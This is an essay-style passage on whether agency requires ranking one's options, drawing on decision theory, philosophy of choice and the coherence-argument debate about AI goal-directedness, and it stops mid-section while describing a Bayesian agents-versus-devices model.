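# Does agency require an ordering of alternatives?

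## What are options, orderings and values?

An agent is something that acts, such as a person signing a lease, a crow dropping a nut on a road, or perhaps a company or a computer program. Much of acting is choosing one thing rather than another. Many writers in philosophy, economics and computer science infer from this that anything that chooses must rank the things it could do by how good it expects them to be. If they are right, an ordering of alternatives is part of the idea of an agent.

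The necessity claim is that every agent has an ordering of its options. The sufficiency claim is that anything that ranks its options is an agent. Neither implies the other. Someone could accept the necessity claim and still deny that a chess program, which ranks moves, is an agent. Someone else could accept the sufficiency claim, and so count the chess program as an agent, but also think that some creatures that rank nothing are agents.

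Both claims concern what an agent is. Decision theory supplies most of the vocabulary, but it is more often about what a rational agent ought to prefer, which is the main question of Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson's *Decision Theory* (2015) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Objects of Choice* (2020), Wolfgang Schwarz separates three uses of the theory: to describe how people choose, to prescribe how they should, and to define what it is to be an agent with certain beliefs and desires. The necessity claim belongs with the third use, so an argument that a sensible agent would have a complete ranking does not by itself show that something without one is not an agent.

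### Options and menus

An option is something the agent could do now, in a sense of "could" that Schwarz explains with two examples. A person who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she believes or wants, whereas a hiker at a junction turns left or right depending on her beliefs and desires and how she combines them. On Schwarz's account, an agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about, and a decision is available if different beliefs or desires would have led to it. The definition includes decisions because a change in someone's state of mind could also make her believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but she can't bring about that belief by deciding to have it.

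None of this requires free will in a strong sense. Schwarz points out that artificial intelligence researchers apply decision theory to systems whose actions they can predict from the systems' design and inputs. It may be wrong to attribute beliefs to a bacterium, so its options need a looser definition. They are the things it would do if its internal state were different.

The option an agent evaluates may also differ from the act it performs. Schwarz imagines someone eating a blueberry that, for all she knows, might be a poisonous tutsan berry. She does eat a blueberry, but the option she has to evaluate is only "eat a berry from this bush", because "eat a blueberry" would leave out the risk of poisoning.

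An agent's menu is the set of options open to it at one time, and these options must exclude one another. A menu can include both "a dog and no cat" and "a cat and no dog", but not both "get a dog" and "get a cat", because a person might get both.

A choice function assigns to every menu the option or options the agent takes from it. It must return at least one option from any non-empty menu, and if it returns several, the agent has not ruled any of them out. Decadt, De Bock and de Cooman (2020), in *Inference with Choice Functions Made Practical*, give the example of a tomato grower with a large foreign order that the government may block. The grower's four plans earn 5, 3, 1 and −2 if the order goes through, and −3, −2, −1 and 1 if it does not. Its adviser rejects the last two plans and stays undecided between the first two, so the choice function returns the first two.

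A choice function need not come from a ranking. Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), describe a polite dinner guest, Erna, who declines the last apple but takes an apple when there is also an orange. She makes a definite choice from each menu, but no single ranking of "apple" against "nothing" produces both choices, as long as those words fully describe her options.

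### Orderings, ties and gaps

A ranking of options is usually defined using the relation "at least as good as". Option X is better than option Y if X is at least as good as Y but Y is not at least as good as X. If each is at least as good as the other, they are equally good, and the agent is indifferent between them. If neither is at least as good as the other, they are incomparable, so neither is better and they are not equally good.

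An ordering, as the word is used here, is transitive: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. An ordering is complete if it relates every pair, so that the answer "no" twice over never occurs. A partial ordering is transitive but may have gaps. (Mathematicians often call this a preorder, and keep "partial order" for the kind that also forbids ties between distinct items.)

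Completeness is easy to assume and often unnecessary. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff observe that someone who prefers one of five objects to all the others has no need to rank the remaining four. But some gaps concern options the agent must choose between. In *Reason and Justice*, the economist Amartya Sen (2016) describes a man who can stop terrorists from destroying the historic city of Nineveh, which would kill nobody, or from murdering a thousand people elsewhere, but cannot do both. The man may consider whether each rescue is at least as good as the other and conclude that neither is. Sen insists that this conclusion is an answer to both questions.

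Incomparability differs from ignorance and from the lack of a common unit, which is usually called incommensurability. An agent may fail to rank two options only because it lacks information or has run out of time, and Sen calls that kind of gap tentative. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* explicitly distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability, and Sen shows that options without a common unit can still be ranked. For example, a person who loves bananas and hates apples ranks them easily, though no unit measures both.

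### Four patches

Consider a forager with four patches of ground to choose from, each with a score for food and a score for safety.

| Patch | Food | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the forager ranks one patch above another only when the first is at least as good on both counts and better on at least one. It then ranks C above D but leaves the other five pairs unranked, because in those pairs each patch is better on one count and worse on the other. The result is a partial ordering.

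An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option on the menu, and maximal if no other option is preferred to it. A, B and C are all maximal, since no option is preferred to any of them. None of the three is optimal, since none is at least as good as the other two, and D is neither maximal nor optimal. Sen makes this distinction central to his account of reasoned choice. In his view, an agent has enough reason to choose a maximal option even when no optimal one exists. In an earlier paper, *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen 1997), he argued that such cases matter in practice because people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging.

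The two ideas give two rules for turning an ordering into a choice function. "Take the best" returns nothing from the four-patch menu, so with this ordering it is not a choice function. "Take anything that nothing beats" returns A, B and C. The two rules agree when the ordering is complete, which may be why people often treat them as the same. Decadt and colleagues build their theory on the second rule. They interpret choosing an option to mean that nothing on the menu is preferred to it. They also start from a count-by-count comparison like the forager's and allow preferences beyond those it gives. The tomato grower's adviser must have gone beyond this comparison, because none of the four plans is at least as good as another in both circumstances.

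Which patches are maximal or optimal also depends on the menu. If we remove C, D becomes maximal, because C was the only patch better than D. If the menu contains only C and D, C is optimal.

The example also shows why a gap is not a tie. If patch A is improved slightly, to (11, 0), it beats the old A but still has no ranking against B, because B is still safer. If A and B had been equally good, the improved A would have had to beat B.

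### Numbers and gambles

The forager could complete its partial ordering in several ways. If it ranks patches by the lower of their two scores, C comes first, D second, and A and B tie for last. If it adds the scores, A and B tie for first with 10, followed by C with 8 and D with 6. Both rules produce complete orderings that keep C above D, but the first puts A and B below C and D while the second puts them above, so the partial ordering does not determine a unique complete one.

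We can assign numbers to any complete ordering of a finite set of options, with higher numbers for better options and equal numbers for ties. Steele and Stefánsson stress how little these numbers may mean. If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, but so do 10, 2 and 1. A lottery with an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam averages 2 on the first numbering, the same as Bangkok, but 5.5 on the second, well above Bangkok's 2. Her ranking of the three cities does not determine which numbering is right.

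To get numbers that can bear averaging, Steele and Stefánsson follow a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Vary the traveller's chance of Cardiff in the lottery until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. Say this happens at a chance of 3/4. Give Amsterdam the value 0 and Cardiff the value 1. The expected benefit of the lottery is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, and then added up:

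1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

Since she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok, Bangkok also gets 3/4. The method works only if her preferences among gambles meet further conditions.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is at 1 and Cardiff is at 5, Bangkok is at 4. On either scale, the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff, and the numbers represent this comparison of differences. It is still meaningless to call one option "twice as good" as another, just as it is meaningless to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C.

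Four levels of structure are now in view, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Structure | What it contains | The four patches |
|---|---|---|
| Bare split | Which options the agent keeps and which it rejects | Keep A, B and C; reject D |
| Partial ordering | Which option is better, for some pairs | C above D, and no other ranking |
| Complete ordering | A place for every option, with ties allowed | By lower score: C, then D, then A and B together |
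| Scalar scale with meaningful differences | How far apart the options are | If the lower score measures value: C at 4, D at 3, A and B at 0, so the drop from D to A is three times the drop from C to D |

A scale fixes a complete ordering, and an ordering, together with a rule for choosing, fixes a split. But a split does not fix an ordering, and an ordering does not fix a scale. The split alone does not even show that C is the patch that keeps D out. Taking one option rather than another is, on its face, only making a split. Ranking options by expected benefit, when results are uncertain and value is numerical, requires the scale in the bottom row. Anyone who infers ranking from choosing therefore has to justify the steps in between.

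### Orderings in behaviour and orderings inside the system

Saying that something has an ordering is also ambiguous. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states. On this approach, which economists developed into revealed preference theory, an observer derives the ordering from behaviour. Steele and Stefánsson report that most philosophers and decision theorists instead think of preference as a kind of judgement that explains choice.

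An as-if ordering fits a system's behaviour, whether or not the system encodes it. According to the Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory*, rational deciders "merely act as if" they maximize expected utility, decision theorists' term for expected benefit. A represented ordering is one the system encodes and uses to select what it does.

Two hypothetical foragers choose among four patches, A to D. The first stores a score for each patch and goes to the highest-scoring patch on the menu. The second has a look-up table with a separate entry for each of the eleven menus that contain two or more patches. By design or by luck, every entry matches what the first forager would do. The same ordering fits both foragers' choices perfectly, but only the first forager uses it. If the food in C rots, the first forager lowers one stored score, and its choices can change on all seven menus that include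 C. The second has to change each of its seven entries for those menus separately.

Steele and Stefánsson note that if preferences are only dispositions to choose, they are automatically complete, assuming the agent must always choose something. Completeness is not guaranteed if preferences are judgements. For example, it is doubtful that anyone must have a view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty.

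Representation also differs from having a mind. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff describe "mentalists", who attribute preferences, as states of mind, only to humans and perhaps higher animals. They think machines, plants and institutions can at most behave in ways that an observer may interpret as choice by preference. But a machine can store scores and act on them, as the first forager does, whereas a plant may do neither. Functionalists, who identify a preference by its role in producing behaviour, have less reason to group machines with plants.

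Weakening the notion of an ordering makes it easier to defend the claim that agency requires one, but harder to defend the claim that having one is sufficient for agency. A single agent with a gap in its ranking would refute the claim that every agent has a represented, complete ordering. The claim that every agent has at least a partial, as-if ordering is much safer. But if such an ordering were sufficient, a great many plants and simple machines would be agents. Accounts of minimal agency, the least that something must have or do to count as an agent, differ over whether to accept that.

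## Why would choosing require ranking the options?

The usual inference from choosing to ranking has four steps.

1. To choose is to take one option rather than another.
2. For the taking to be the agent's own choice, and not just something that happens to it, something in the agent must favour the option it takes.
3. Favouring is comparative: to favour one thing is to favour it over something else.
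4. So the agent ranks the option it takes above the options it rejects.

Suppose a woman in a café orders tea rather than coffee. If her elbow had knocked the "tea" button on the order screen, she would have got tea without choosing it. On this argument, choosing tea also requires her to lean towards it. If she had leaned just as much towards coffee, her leanings could not have settled which one she ordered. So she ranks tea above coffee, at least for now.

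Philosophers sometimes give the argument a transcendental form, starting from something nobody disputes and working back to what must be true for it to be possible. People do choose between very different goods, such as a career and a friendship, so they must be able to compare and balance them. This version requires only that a rational agent can in principle say which course she prefers, however mixed the goods and evils on each side, so it needs no common unit of value. She can also have this ability without using it every time she chooses.

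### Choosing, justifying and comparing

The four-step argument is about what choosing is. It is easy to confuse with two other claims, one about justification (a choice is justified only if the options compare in the right way) and one about psychology (choosers compare their options before they act).

The philosopher Ruth Chang, in her *Introduction* (1997) to a collection of essays on incomparability, uses an example to distinguish choosing from justifying a choice. The judge of a piano competition must award first prize to Anastice or Beatrice on the basis of musical talent. If the judge picks Anastice because she played the judge's favourite Chopin, the judge has made a choice but has not justified it. Chang also warns against inferring from the judge's decision that the two pianists were comparable in talent all along.

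Chang defends the claim about justification, which she calls comparativism. On this view, how the options compare with respect to what matters in the choice determines whether the choice is justified. In *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* (2012), she adds that comparativism is not a view about deliberation, so the options must be comparable but the agent need not have compared them. The comparison also need not be a matter of more and less, since one reason can defeat another by silencing it altogether as well as by outweighing it.

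Chang rejects the argument that comparativism follows from the nature of choice, even though she is a comparativist herself. James Okapal, one of her critics, credits her with the most detailed comparativist view there is. In *Comparison and the Justification of Choice* (1998), she illustrates the argument with a dessert menu. Someone does not strictly choose the lemon tart if it is the only dessert, so choosing is always choosing one thing as opposed to another, which suggests that the merits of the two must be comparable. She replies that choosing requires at most that the chooser recognise the alternatives and give them due consideration. A person might think about what other lives would be like and then choose a life of quiet contemplation simply because it appeals.

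Comparativism can still be connected to agency, but only to rational agency. Chang argues that if two careers really are incomparable, someone who goes for one of them is only "plumping", which means selecting arbitrarily, for no reason, and outside the scope of rational agency. She finds this hard to believe of important decisions, and takes it as evidence that hard choices are not cases of incomparability. Even if she is right about plumping, someone who falls down a cliff and shoots out an arm to catch a branch exercises what she calls "mere animal agency", and probably hasn't chosen anything. The four-step argument starts from choosing, so it doesn't apply to agents that only ever act in this way unless we add the premise that every agent chooses.

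### Must favouring be comparative?

The first two steps are fairly safe. Taking one option rather than another only divides the options into what the agent keeps and what it rejects. Requiring that something in the agent favour the option rules out accidents such as the knocked button. (If "favour" meant only "cause the agent to take", an entry in a look-up table would favour an option too, and favouring would not imply a ranking inside the agent.) The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that favouring is comparative.

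Ordinary language gives this claim mixed support. "Prefer" usually takes two objects, but "like" and "want" take one. Even "prefer" need not involve a comparison, as Adrian Piper concedes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* (2008), although her own theory of choice relies on comparing options in pairs. She describes a gentleman who prefers blondes and is always attracted to them, but doesn't necessarily choose a blonde over someone else. Her character Myrtle also prefers blonds, but between a blond suitor and any other she always chooses the one with the better sense of humour, so her preference for blonds doesn't order her options.

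Several philosophers hold that the grounds for a choice need not be a comparison. Chang summarises their views before arguing against them:

- Michael Stocker thinks that the concrete merits of an option can be enough. A reader may be justified in choosing the novel *An Instance of the Fingerpost* over *Lord Jim* for its particular erudition and suspense, even if the two books are incomparable.
- Charles Taylor looks to the chooser's sense of the shape of her life and of how different goods fit into it.
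- The "specificationists", among them Elijah Millgram, Henry Richardson and David Wiggins, think that deliberation works out more exactly what the values at stake amount to, and that the result supplies the grounds for choosing.
- For Elizabeth Anderson, the grounds are norms about which attitudes are appropriate. If someone is justified in saving her mother's life at the cost of a friendship, the reason is that this expresses love for her mother, and not that it is better in some respect.

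Steven Lukes makes a point close to Anderson's about a monk's celibacy, which he regards as a sacrifice that sacred values demand.

These views are about what justifies a choice, but they are also a problem for the four-step argument if people sometimes choose on such grounds. For example, a reader who chooses a novel for its suspense, with no opinion about how it compares with *Lord Jim*, favours the novel without ranking the two.

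Chang grants that many of these justifications, such as a duty to one's family, are not comparisons. But she distinguishes a reason from whatever gives it force. The premises of an inference support its conclusion because of a rule of inference, which is not itself a premise. Similarly, she argues, every reason that justifies a choice gets its force from a comparison. For example, the fun of going out to dinner can justify going out rather than staying at home to grade papers, but not if grading would be much more fun.

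The dinner example shows that a better alternative can defeat a reason. This falls short of showing that the reason has force only when dinner compares favourably with grading. Joseph Raz, whom Chang treats as her main opponent, holds that a choice is justified as long as it is not worse than any alternative. In other words, it is enough that the option is maximal. His condition also rules out the dull dinner, so the example does not decide between them. They disagree about incomparable pairs. (Chang suspects that many supposedly incomparable pairs stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity.)

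Chang objects to Raz that choices are not justified by default. Brushing one's teeth is legal because the law has no rule about it, but practical reason governs every intentional action, so the absence of a rule cannot justify a choice. A defender of Raz could reply that the fun of the dinner is a reason for going, so the choice does not depend on the absence of a rule. I think this reply is fair, and it makes the case for requiring comparison weakest when the options are hardest to rank.

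Chang also holds that people always compare options in some respect, and that in each choice a single, more comprehensive value settles how the competing values weigh against one another. To argue for this, she imagines God choosing between two candidates for a philosophy post, one with more technical prowess and one with a more enjoyable teaching style. She says that without further circumstances even God could not know which quality gives the greater reason, because there is no fact to know. Okapal objects that this argument is circular because it only restates its conclusion. He is sympathetic to a view on which an act of judgement balances the competing principles. On that view people still compare options, but no single value has to settle the comparison.

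The case for step 3 is stronger if we ask what explains a choice rather than what justifies it. Suppose both novels appeal to the reader. The appeal of the one she takes does not explain why she took it rather than *Lord Jim*, which also appealed to her, so something else must have made the difference. If the one she took appealed to her more, she ranked them. But it may have been nearer, or the first she picked up that was good enough (economists call this satisficing). An explanation of her choice has to include some difference between the two novels, but she need not have registered that difference by comparing them.

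Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, show how a ranking can arise from reasons that each concern a single option. If someone goes to a café because it has coffee, the fact that it has coffee is one of her motivating reasons, meaning a consideration that affects her preferences, whether or not it should. A "weighing relation" ranks combinations of reasons, for example "I have enough food and I am healthy" above having neither. She prefers one option to another exactly when the reasons true of the first rank above the reasons true of the second. Dietrich and List assume that these preferences are complete and transitive. They also note that their analysis could connect reasons directly to choice functions, without using preferences. The theory therefore gives a way to model choosers as ranking their options, but it doesn't show that all choosers must do so.

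### Comparison inside the chooser

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, make comparing alternatives a requirement for agency. They assume that an agent must be able to construct a world-model (an internal representation of its surroundings and its own place in them), use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. Because the last condition only requires an ability, an agent may sometimes choose badly.

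In one example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. Exercise is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth −10, and the chance of rain is 0.8. Walking is worth −5 if it rains and 5 if it stays dry, so its expected utility is −3. She should take the bus if its expected utility is higher.

To evaluate two actions, the agent has to run its model once for each, so it needs two copies of the same information. But no quantum operation can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown state (the no-cloning theorem). Adlam and colleagues conclude that a system with no classical parts, where nothing settles into stable, copyable states, cannot be an agent in their sense. They also argue that no quantum operation could reliably carry out whichever action had done better, even if the environment supplied unlimited copies.

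This proof relies little on expected utility. Adlam and colleagues call it an idealisation, leave out probabilities, and score each action by how close it brings a system to a target state. The imagined agent only has to find out, on one occasion, which of two actions brings the system closer to that state.

Adlam and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the only concept of agency. They set aside broader ones that include thermostats because they want to capture everyday human deliberation. As evidence, they cite an experiment by Kulakova and colleagues (2017), in which people's sense of agency was strongest when alternative actions led to distinct outcomes. But the experiment concerns when people feel that they are acting, and a creature could act without that feeling. Adlam and colleagues also argue that no realistic look-up table could replace a world-model in a complex environment, since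 the table would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays, timing and goals. This is a good reason to expect successful agents in varied surroundings to predict and compare outcomes, but it is less clearly a reason to deny that a simple creature in simple surroundings is an agent.

The definition also has the odd consequence that a device that could reliably reach its goal from any starting state would not be an agent, because it would never need to deliberate. They accept this, but anyone who finds it hard to accept will probably read the three conditions as describing only one kind of agent, the kind that deliberates.

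### Rex's three choices

Piper holds that a conscious and intentional chooser must have the concept of one thing's ranking above another and apply it consistently over a series of pairwise comparisons. While comparing two options, the chooser must also remember how they relate to the third. Elsewhere in the same volume, Piper defines strict preference for such a chooser as selecting one option and rejecting the other. Under that definition, choosing an option already means ranking it above the rejected one, so the substantive question is what it takes to be a conscious and intentional chooser.

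She illustrates the two conditions in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* (2008) with three characters who compare options F, G and H in pairs. Winifred takes F over G and then G over H. When she comes to F and H, she remembers both earlier rankings and concludes that F is above H. Wallace has the memory but lacks the concept of ranking superiority, so Piper does not count him as preferring anything. Rex has the concept, but by the third comparison he has forgotten the first two, and he takes H over F. Piper then applies transitivity to each pair of his choices:

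- G over H and H over F imply G over F, but he took F over G.
- H over F and F over G imply H over G, but he took G over H.
- F over G and G over H imply F over H, but he took H over F.

Everything now ranks above everything else, and Piper concludes that Rex has not ranked the three options at all.

Each line of this derivation uses transitivity. Without it, Rex's three choices form a cycle but do not contradict one another. Piper acknowledges that standard decision-theoretic notation contains no contradiction here, but argues that transitivity is part of the concept of a genuine preference. She writes that by ranking F over G and G over H, "one thereby ranks F over ...". She finds support in the decision theorist Leonard Savage, who wrote that when he looked at such a cycle of his own, at least one member was "not a preference at all, at any rate not any more". But "not any more" suggests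 that it may have been a preference until he looked at all three together.

In a footnote in her first volume, Piper allows that a chooser who forgets her earlier comparisons can still apply the concept of ranking superiority "locally", to the two options in front of her on each trial. But the chooser has not ranked all three options consistently. Piper thinks that intentional agency would break down if selections depended too radically on the moment, and this is plausible for agents with plans and projects. But a person with severe amnesia can still choose soup over salad at lunch.

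### How much ranking does one choice need?

If the four-step argument is sound, the forager in the earlier example must rank patch C above A, B and D when it chooses C from the four. This ranking covers only three of the six pairs, because it leaves A, B and D unranked among themselves. A single choice therefore doesn't require a complete ordering unless there are only two options. It may not even require ranking the chosen option above the others, because people also choose between options they consider equally good.

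Transitivity doesn't constrain the forager here either, because it applies only to chains of rankings, and C is the higher option in every pair that the forager has to rank. Piper makes a related point in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* (2014). Her example, taken from earlier decision theorists, is a job candidate, Mr S., who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. If the department offers him all three posts at once, she argues, he can make only one choice, and whichever post he takes is the one he most prefers. He would need to make several choices to produce a cycle. Her argument assumes that choices reveal preferences. Someone who thinks of preferences as judgements could say that Mr S. already has cyclic preferences when he makes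 the single choice, but then the cycle comes from his earlier judgements and not from his choosing.

Choosing C does not require any view about how much better C is. The ranking may also hold in only one respect. Piper describes Gertrude, who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla because it is sweeter, vanilla to coffee because she likes the taste more, and coffee to chocolate because it is smoother. According to Piper, this happens because Gertrude has not ranked sweetness, taste and texture against one another. She can give a comparative reason for each choice, but none of these reasons commits her to anything about the next pair. To have a lasting order of flavours, she must also decide how much each quality matters and stick to that decision, but choosing one flavour over another does not require her to do so.

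## Does any behaviour at all fit some ordering?

Any single choice fits some ordering, so the necessity claim may be true only because it is empty. If the forager goes to patch D, which has less food than C and is less safe, an observer can still say that it ranks D above the other three patches, perhaps because it likes bare ground. An observer can rank the chosen option first on any menu, so one choice can never show that an agent lacks an ordering. Choices from several menus can show this if the menus share options, because an ordering that explains one choice limits which choices from the other menus it can also explain.

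### Alpha and beta

Two conditions on choice functions make this precise. An agent "keeps" an option if its choice function returns that option from the menu.

- Contraction, or Sen's alpha: if the agent keeps x from a menu, it also keeps x from every smaller menu that contains x and otherwise only options from the first menu.
- Expansion, or Sen's beta: if the agent keeps both x and y from a menu, then from any larger menu that includes the first one it keeps both or neither.

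A diner who takes soup from a menu of soup, salad and pie satisfies alpha only if she still takes soup when the pie runs out. The philosophy paper *Rational choice* gives an example that breaks beta. Someone would take either apples or bananas when those are the only options, but when cherries are also available she would take apples or cherries and not bananas.

Suppose we know which options an agent keeps from every finite menu. Its choices then fit a complete, transitive ordering exactly when alpha and beta both hold. Here "fit" means that the agent keeps all the optimal options and no others. *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson, 2005) reviews the classical results of this type.

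The easy direction of the proof is that choices which fit an ordering satisfy alpha and beta. Alpha holds because an option that is at least as good as everything on a menu is also at least as good as everything on part of it. For beta, suppose x and y tie for the top of a small menu. They are then equally good, so if one is at the top of a larger menu containing both, the other is too.

For the other direction, we define x as at least as good as y if the agent keeps x from {x, y}. This relation is complete because the agent must keep something from each pair. To show that it is transitive, suppose x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z. If the agent keeps z from {x, y, z}, then by alpha it keeps z from {y, z}. It also keeps y from that pair, so by beta it keeps y from all three. If it keeps y from all three, the same argument with {x, y} shows that it keeps x. Since the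 agent must keep at least one of the three, it keeps x in every case. By alpha it then keeps x from {x, z}, so x is at least as good as z. Similar steps show that the agent keeps exactly the best options from every menu.

This test can be very demanding. Suppose the forager always settles on exactly one patch. It faces six menus of two patches, four of three and one of four, so there are 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 possible patterns of choice. Only 24 of them, one for each strict ranking of four patches, satisfy alpha. (Beta rules out nothing here, since the forager never keeps two patches at once.)

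The larger menus matter because choices from pairs alone can satisfy both conditions without fitting any transitive ordering. Piper's character Rex, who took F over G, G over H and H over F, breaks neither condition as long as he faces only pairs. He breaks alpha as soon as he chooses from all three. If he takes F, for example, alpha requires him to take F over H, but he took H.

Violations of beta can reveal gaps in a ranking. The forager with the partial ordering keeps any patch that nothing beats, so it keeps both A and D when they are the only two. From all four patches it keeps A but rejects D, because C beats D. This violates beta, so no complete ordering fits. But an observer usually sees only the patch the forager goes to, not the others it would have accepted. An agent that ranks everything equally may take anything, so total indifference fits any such record. To avoid this problem,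 the observer has to assume that the agent rejects whatever it leaves, or else watch it face the same menus many times.

### Choices that depend on the menu

Suppose someone chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. The first choice requires x to be strictly better than y, since she rejected y. The second requires y to be at least as good as x. No ordering can meet both requirements. The choices also violate alpha, which requires anyone who chooses y from all three to choose it from {x, y} as well.

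Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that there may be nothing wrong with this person. If x is taking nothing, y an apple and z a second apple, she may be too polite to take the last apple, like the dinner guest Erna. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than stay at home, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Sen concludes that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

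Both examples are compatible with an ordering of something. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain the tea example by distinguishing options from outcomes. The guest ranks tea in a drug-free house first, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people take cocaine, and taking cocaine last. Suppose he values the first three at 10, 5 and 0, and at first thinks the house is 90 per cent likely to be drug-free. Going to tea is then worth 9, which beats staying at home. Once he hears about the cocaine, going to tea is worth 0, so he prefers to stay at home. The new information changes his choice without changing his ranking of outcomes.

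To explain the apple case, Bossert and Suzumura add a list of forbidden choices, each pairing a menu with an option that a norm rules out on that menu. The guest takes the best option the norm permits, and can prefer an apple to no apple throughout. This theory is testable if we know the norm in advance, but they require only that the norm permit something on every menu. If an observer may infer the norm from the choices, he can make any behaviour fit by forbidding whatever the agent rejected and declaring everything else equally good.

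A person can also have an ordering and still fail the test because she conceals it. *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (Ridout 2021) describes someone who cares little about a charity but doesn't want to look selfish. She would most like an even chance of $10 for herself. She chooses it over a certain $6 for the charity, because others might think she likes risk. She also chooses it over a one-in-four chance of $24 for the charity, because others might think she dislikes risk. When all three are available, neither explanation works, because a cautious person would choose the certain donation and a risk-lover would choose the $24 gamble. So she gives up the $10 gamble and breaks alpha. In Ridout's model she has a complete ordering throughout, but applies it only to options that some acceptable preference would put first.

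Failing the test therefore shows only that no single ordering of the options, as the observer describes them, fits the choices. It may not even show irrationality, since *Rational choice* argues that rational people can break both alpha and beta.

### Redescribing the options

The polite guest's choices also fit an ordering if we describe her options more finely. She ranks taking the last apple below taking nothing, and taking one of two apples above it. This seems fair, because the difference matters to her. But the same method makes any choices fit an ordering. We can label every option with the menu it appears on, so that "x when offered with y" and "x when offered with y and z" are different options. No labelled option appears on two menus, so no choice can violate alpha or beta. Then we rank all the labelled options the agent chooses above all those it rejects. For the forager, the four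 patches become 28 labelled patches, and all 20,736 patterns of choice fit an ordering.

The philosopher John Broome raises this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that staying at home looks cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering. His preferences no longer form a cycle if we split staying at home into two options, according to what he turned down. Staying at home when he could have visited Rome then ranks first, followed by visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. Broome replies that if people may always split options this way, transitivity rules out nothing. He proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one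 to the other. Alternatively, we may split outcomes freely, but rationality requires indifference between two versions when nothing justifies a preference between them.

Broome's limits are meant for rationality and are less suitable for defining agency. A man with a foolish obsession about which trips he has turned down is still an agent, and the obsession may well explain what he does. James Dreier's test suits agency better. He would ask whether Maurice himself cares about the relation between staying at home and the trip he is refusing. For creatures that can't answer, we could split an option only where the creature registers the difference. This limit would stop us splitting patch C for a forager that scores each patch separately. But the forager with the look-up table registers the whole menu every time, so the limit allows all 28 labelled patches, however arbitrary the table is.

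### Rewarding whatever a system does

A similar construction exists in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to increase a reward signal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, consider a policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. If the reward is +1 whenever the system takes the policy's action and −1 otherwise, the policy receives 10 over ten steps, while another policy that departs from it twice receives 6. Any such policy is therefore optimal for the reward constructed from it in this way.

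The reward adds very little to a description of the policy. If we change the penalty to −100 for some of the other actions, the same policy still ranks first, but the order of the other policies may change. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh contrast this division into optimal and suboptimal behaviour with preferences that compare any two behaviours. We can learn only the division by observing what a system does.

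In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah uses the same point against an argument about advanced AI. Coherence arguments say that anyone who departs from expected utility theory is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. Some people infer that a highly capable AI would maximise expected utility and would therefore pursue goals. Shah rejects the step from maximising expected utility to pursuing goals, because a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that gives the highest value to exactly that sequence of twitches. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could value that history above every other.

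Grace (2021) argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. By "goal-directed" she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Training and natural selection could push systems towards this behaviour, since both tend to weed out systems that waste energy repeatedly returning to where they started. This is a good reason to expect many trained or evolved systems to act as if they rank outcomes. But it relies on training and selection depending on results, and coherence alone doesn't imply that a system values results rather than sequences of twitches.

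### Agents and devices

The twitching robot's utility function seems fraudulent because it just repeats the list of twitches. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes two ways of explaining a system, which helps to show what is wrong. We can predict the system from its physical workings, or we can treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newtonian physics does.

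Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. They give equal starting probability to two hypotheses about a system: that it is a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or an agent, which pursues a goal with occasional errors. Each hypothesis covers many particular devices or goals, and they average over these to find how probable each hypothesis makes the observed behaviour. Bayes' rule then gives

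P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move based on its last move and what is in the cell in front of it. An agent heads for one of the balloons. The scores below are negative logarithms of the path's probability, so lower is better, and a one-point difference changes the probability by a factor of about 2.7.

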